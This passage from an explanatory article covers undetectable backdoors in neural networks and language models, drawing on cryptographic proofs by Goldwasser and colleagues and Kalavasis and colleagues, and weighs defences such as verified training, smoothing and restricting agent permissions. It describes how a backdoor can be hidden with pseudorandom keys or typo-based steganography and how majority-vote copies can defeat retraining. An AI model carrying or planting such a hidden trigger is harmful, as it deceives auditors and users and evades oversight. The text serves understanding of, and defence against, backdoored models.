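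The backdoor contains a stored number and opens only if a secret code in the input generates that number. The generator stretches a code of λ bits into a number of 2λ bits, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all the numbers of that length. With λ = 128, a truly random number has at most a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being one of them. The proof then combines two facts:

1. If the stored number were truly random, almost certainly no code would open the backdoor. The circuit would behave exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable.
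2. No efficient test can tell a truly random number from one that the generator produced. The circuit with a working backdoor therefore looks the same as the circuit whose backdoor never opens.

For image classifiers and similar networks, the code goes into the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so the version for language models uses steganography, which hides one message inside another. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that a normal spelling could represent 0 and a common typo 1. A 128-bit code would then need a prompt with at least 128 words that could carry a typo. The network contains both an honest language model and a malicious one, and it switches to the malicious one when the code appears.

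These results require more assumptions than the earlier ones. Both need one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The language-model version also needs a suitable steganographic function, and the typo scheme is only an illustration of one. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

As with Lazarus, the attacker adds the backdoor after training, so the data contain no trace of it. Having the original model helps with Lazarus but probably would not help here. The proof compares obfuscated versions of the same starting circuit, and even an honest obfuscation would make the released weights look completely different from the original's. But the backdoor is undetectable only among obfuscated models, and an auditor could still refuse those, since an obfuscated network would stand out among ordinary ones.

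### How much the proofs rule out

None of the white-box proofs covers a language model trained and released in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pretrained model's weights have no known distribution, so the attacker has no precise definition of normal weights to imitate. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the constructions based on obfuscation inefficient and far from practical.

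Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. In most networks, training changes all of the random starting weights, whereas the gᵢ never change. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive full training. Results for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are weaker so far. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, researchers have built transformer backdoors that nobody can efficiently trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights, but these backdoors are not fully undetectable.

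If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proofs still show that no efficient inspection method can certify every kind of model as free of backdoors. The limit is much broader for an auditor with only query access, because the signature construction works on any classifier. A test may be very good at finding the backdoors that attackers actually use, but a clean result can't prove that a model is safe.

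The researchers' theorems show only that some backdoors are undetectable, so their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" goes too far. Many of the methods tested on real models do find backdoors. A guarantee for one particular type of model also remains possible in principle, but anyone who offers one would need to prove that the training method leaves no room for this kind of tampering. Good detection rates on known attacks do not prove that. Similarly, Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as saying of practical scanners that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

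The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness, which are meant to show that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, the backdoored version would look identical to a robust one, yet a small change to any input could flip its answer.

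### Verifying the training run

If inspecting the model is not enough, an auditor can ask for evidence of how the supplier made it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifiable delegation, in which the supplier proves that it ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. Checking the proof takes much less work than training the model.

Such a proof would expose a later edit to the weights, because the edited model would not match the result of the verified run. It would also show that the supplier used the dataset it handed over. But a supplier could train correctly on poisoned examples and get a valid proof for a backdoored model, so the auditor would still have to examine the data.

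The proof must also cover the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to do this. The auditor can provide the numbers, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

Programs usually generate their random numbers from a short starting value called a seed. A record of the seed is more useful than a list of the numbers, because the auditor can run a standard generator and check that it produces the same list. An attacker would then need a seed that happens to produce the backdoor. For any given key, an honestly drawn vector gives a product within 0.05 of a half-integer about 10% of the time. The chance that 100 features all do so is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so trying one seed after another would not work. It is still safer for the auditor to choose the seed, because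 a supplier who tries many might find one that produces a weaker flaw.

If the computation is exactly repeatable, an auditor with the data, the code and the seeds could also repeat the training and compare the weights. As with retraining to find a poisoned source, the cost makes this realistic mainly for fine-tuning.

Goldwasser and colleagues only propose verified training in their 2022 paper. They cite existing methods for proving that an outsourced computation is correct, but they do not apply one to a real training run. They expect that training a model and proving it was trained correctly would take the supplier considerably more computation than training alone. Verification works best when the customer specifies the algorithm and the supplier only provides computing power. It is much harder when the customer pays for expertise and lets the supplier decide how to train the model, which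 is closer to what happens when a company buys a finished language model.

### Repair without detection

A defender can also try to disable any backdoor without finding out whether one exists, for example by training the model further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training can fail completely. An attacker can replace a network with three copies of itself and take a majority vote. Changing any single weight then affects at most one copy, or shifts the vote too little to matter, so the output stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on the effect of a tiny change to that weight alone. Since every such effect is zero, gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, whatever the new training data.

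This proof relies on units that output only 0 or 1, unlike the smoother units in most modern networks. A defender would also notice that training had no effect. The signature backdoor usually survives further training even without the three copies, because its signature check stays inactive on every input the defender can produce. It is an open question whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers can survive further training.

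Smoothing has a more encouraging guarantee. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's answers. Suppose a loan classifier gives scores from −1 to 1, and an application scores −0.6 normally but 1 when the backdoor is activated. If the defender averages the scores of 100 noisy copies and only one activates the backdoor, the result is about −0.58, and the bank still refuses the loan.

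Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing over a distance σ prevents changes much smaller than σ from having a large effect on the answer. The proof holds for any model, even a malicious one. It does assume that the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next, since otherwise averaging would make the model much less accurate. The defender needs only query access, and the number of queries per input does not grow with the size of the model.

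The defender has to choose the noise level σ without knowing how large the attacker's changes are. More noise blocks larger changes but makes ordinary answers worse. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger change, or add error correction so that the signature survives the noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless.

Smoothing is also harder to apply to text, because there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest countering their own typo-based backdoor by having another language model correct the prompt first, but they expect modified attacks to get around such fixes. The defensive backdoors that Kim and Lee, and Huang and colleagues, used on language models also work without detecting the original backdoor, and they have the advantage of having been tested on real models. However, those tests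 cover particular attacks and do not guarantee protection against others.

An operator can also limit what a backdoor can do if it activates. For AI agents, Microsoft recommends granting only the permissions a task needs, running generated code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These measures work the same way whether the backdoor came from poisoned data, edited weights or doctored random numbers, but they do not stop an agent from misusing the permissions it still has.
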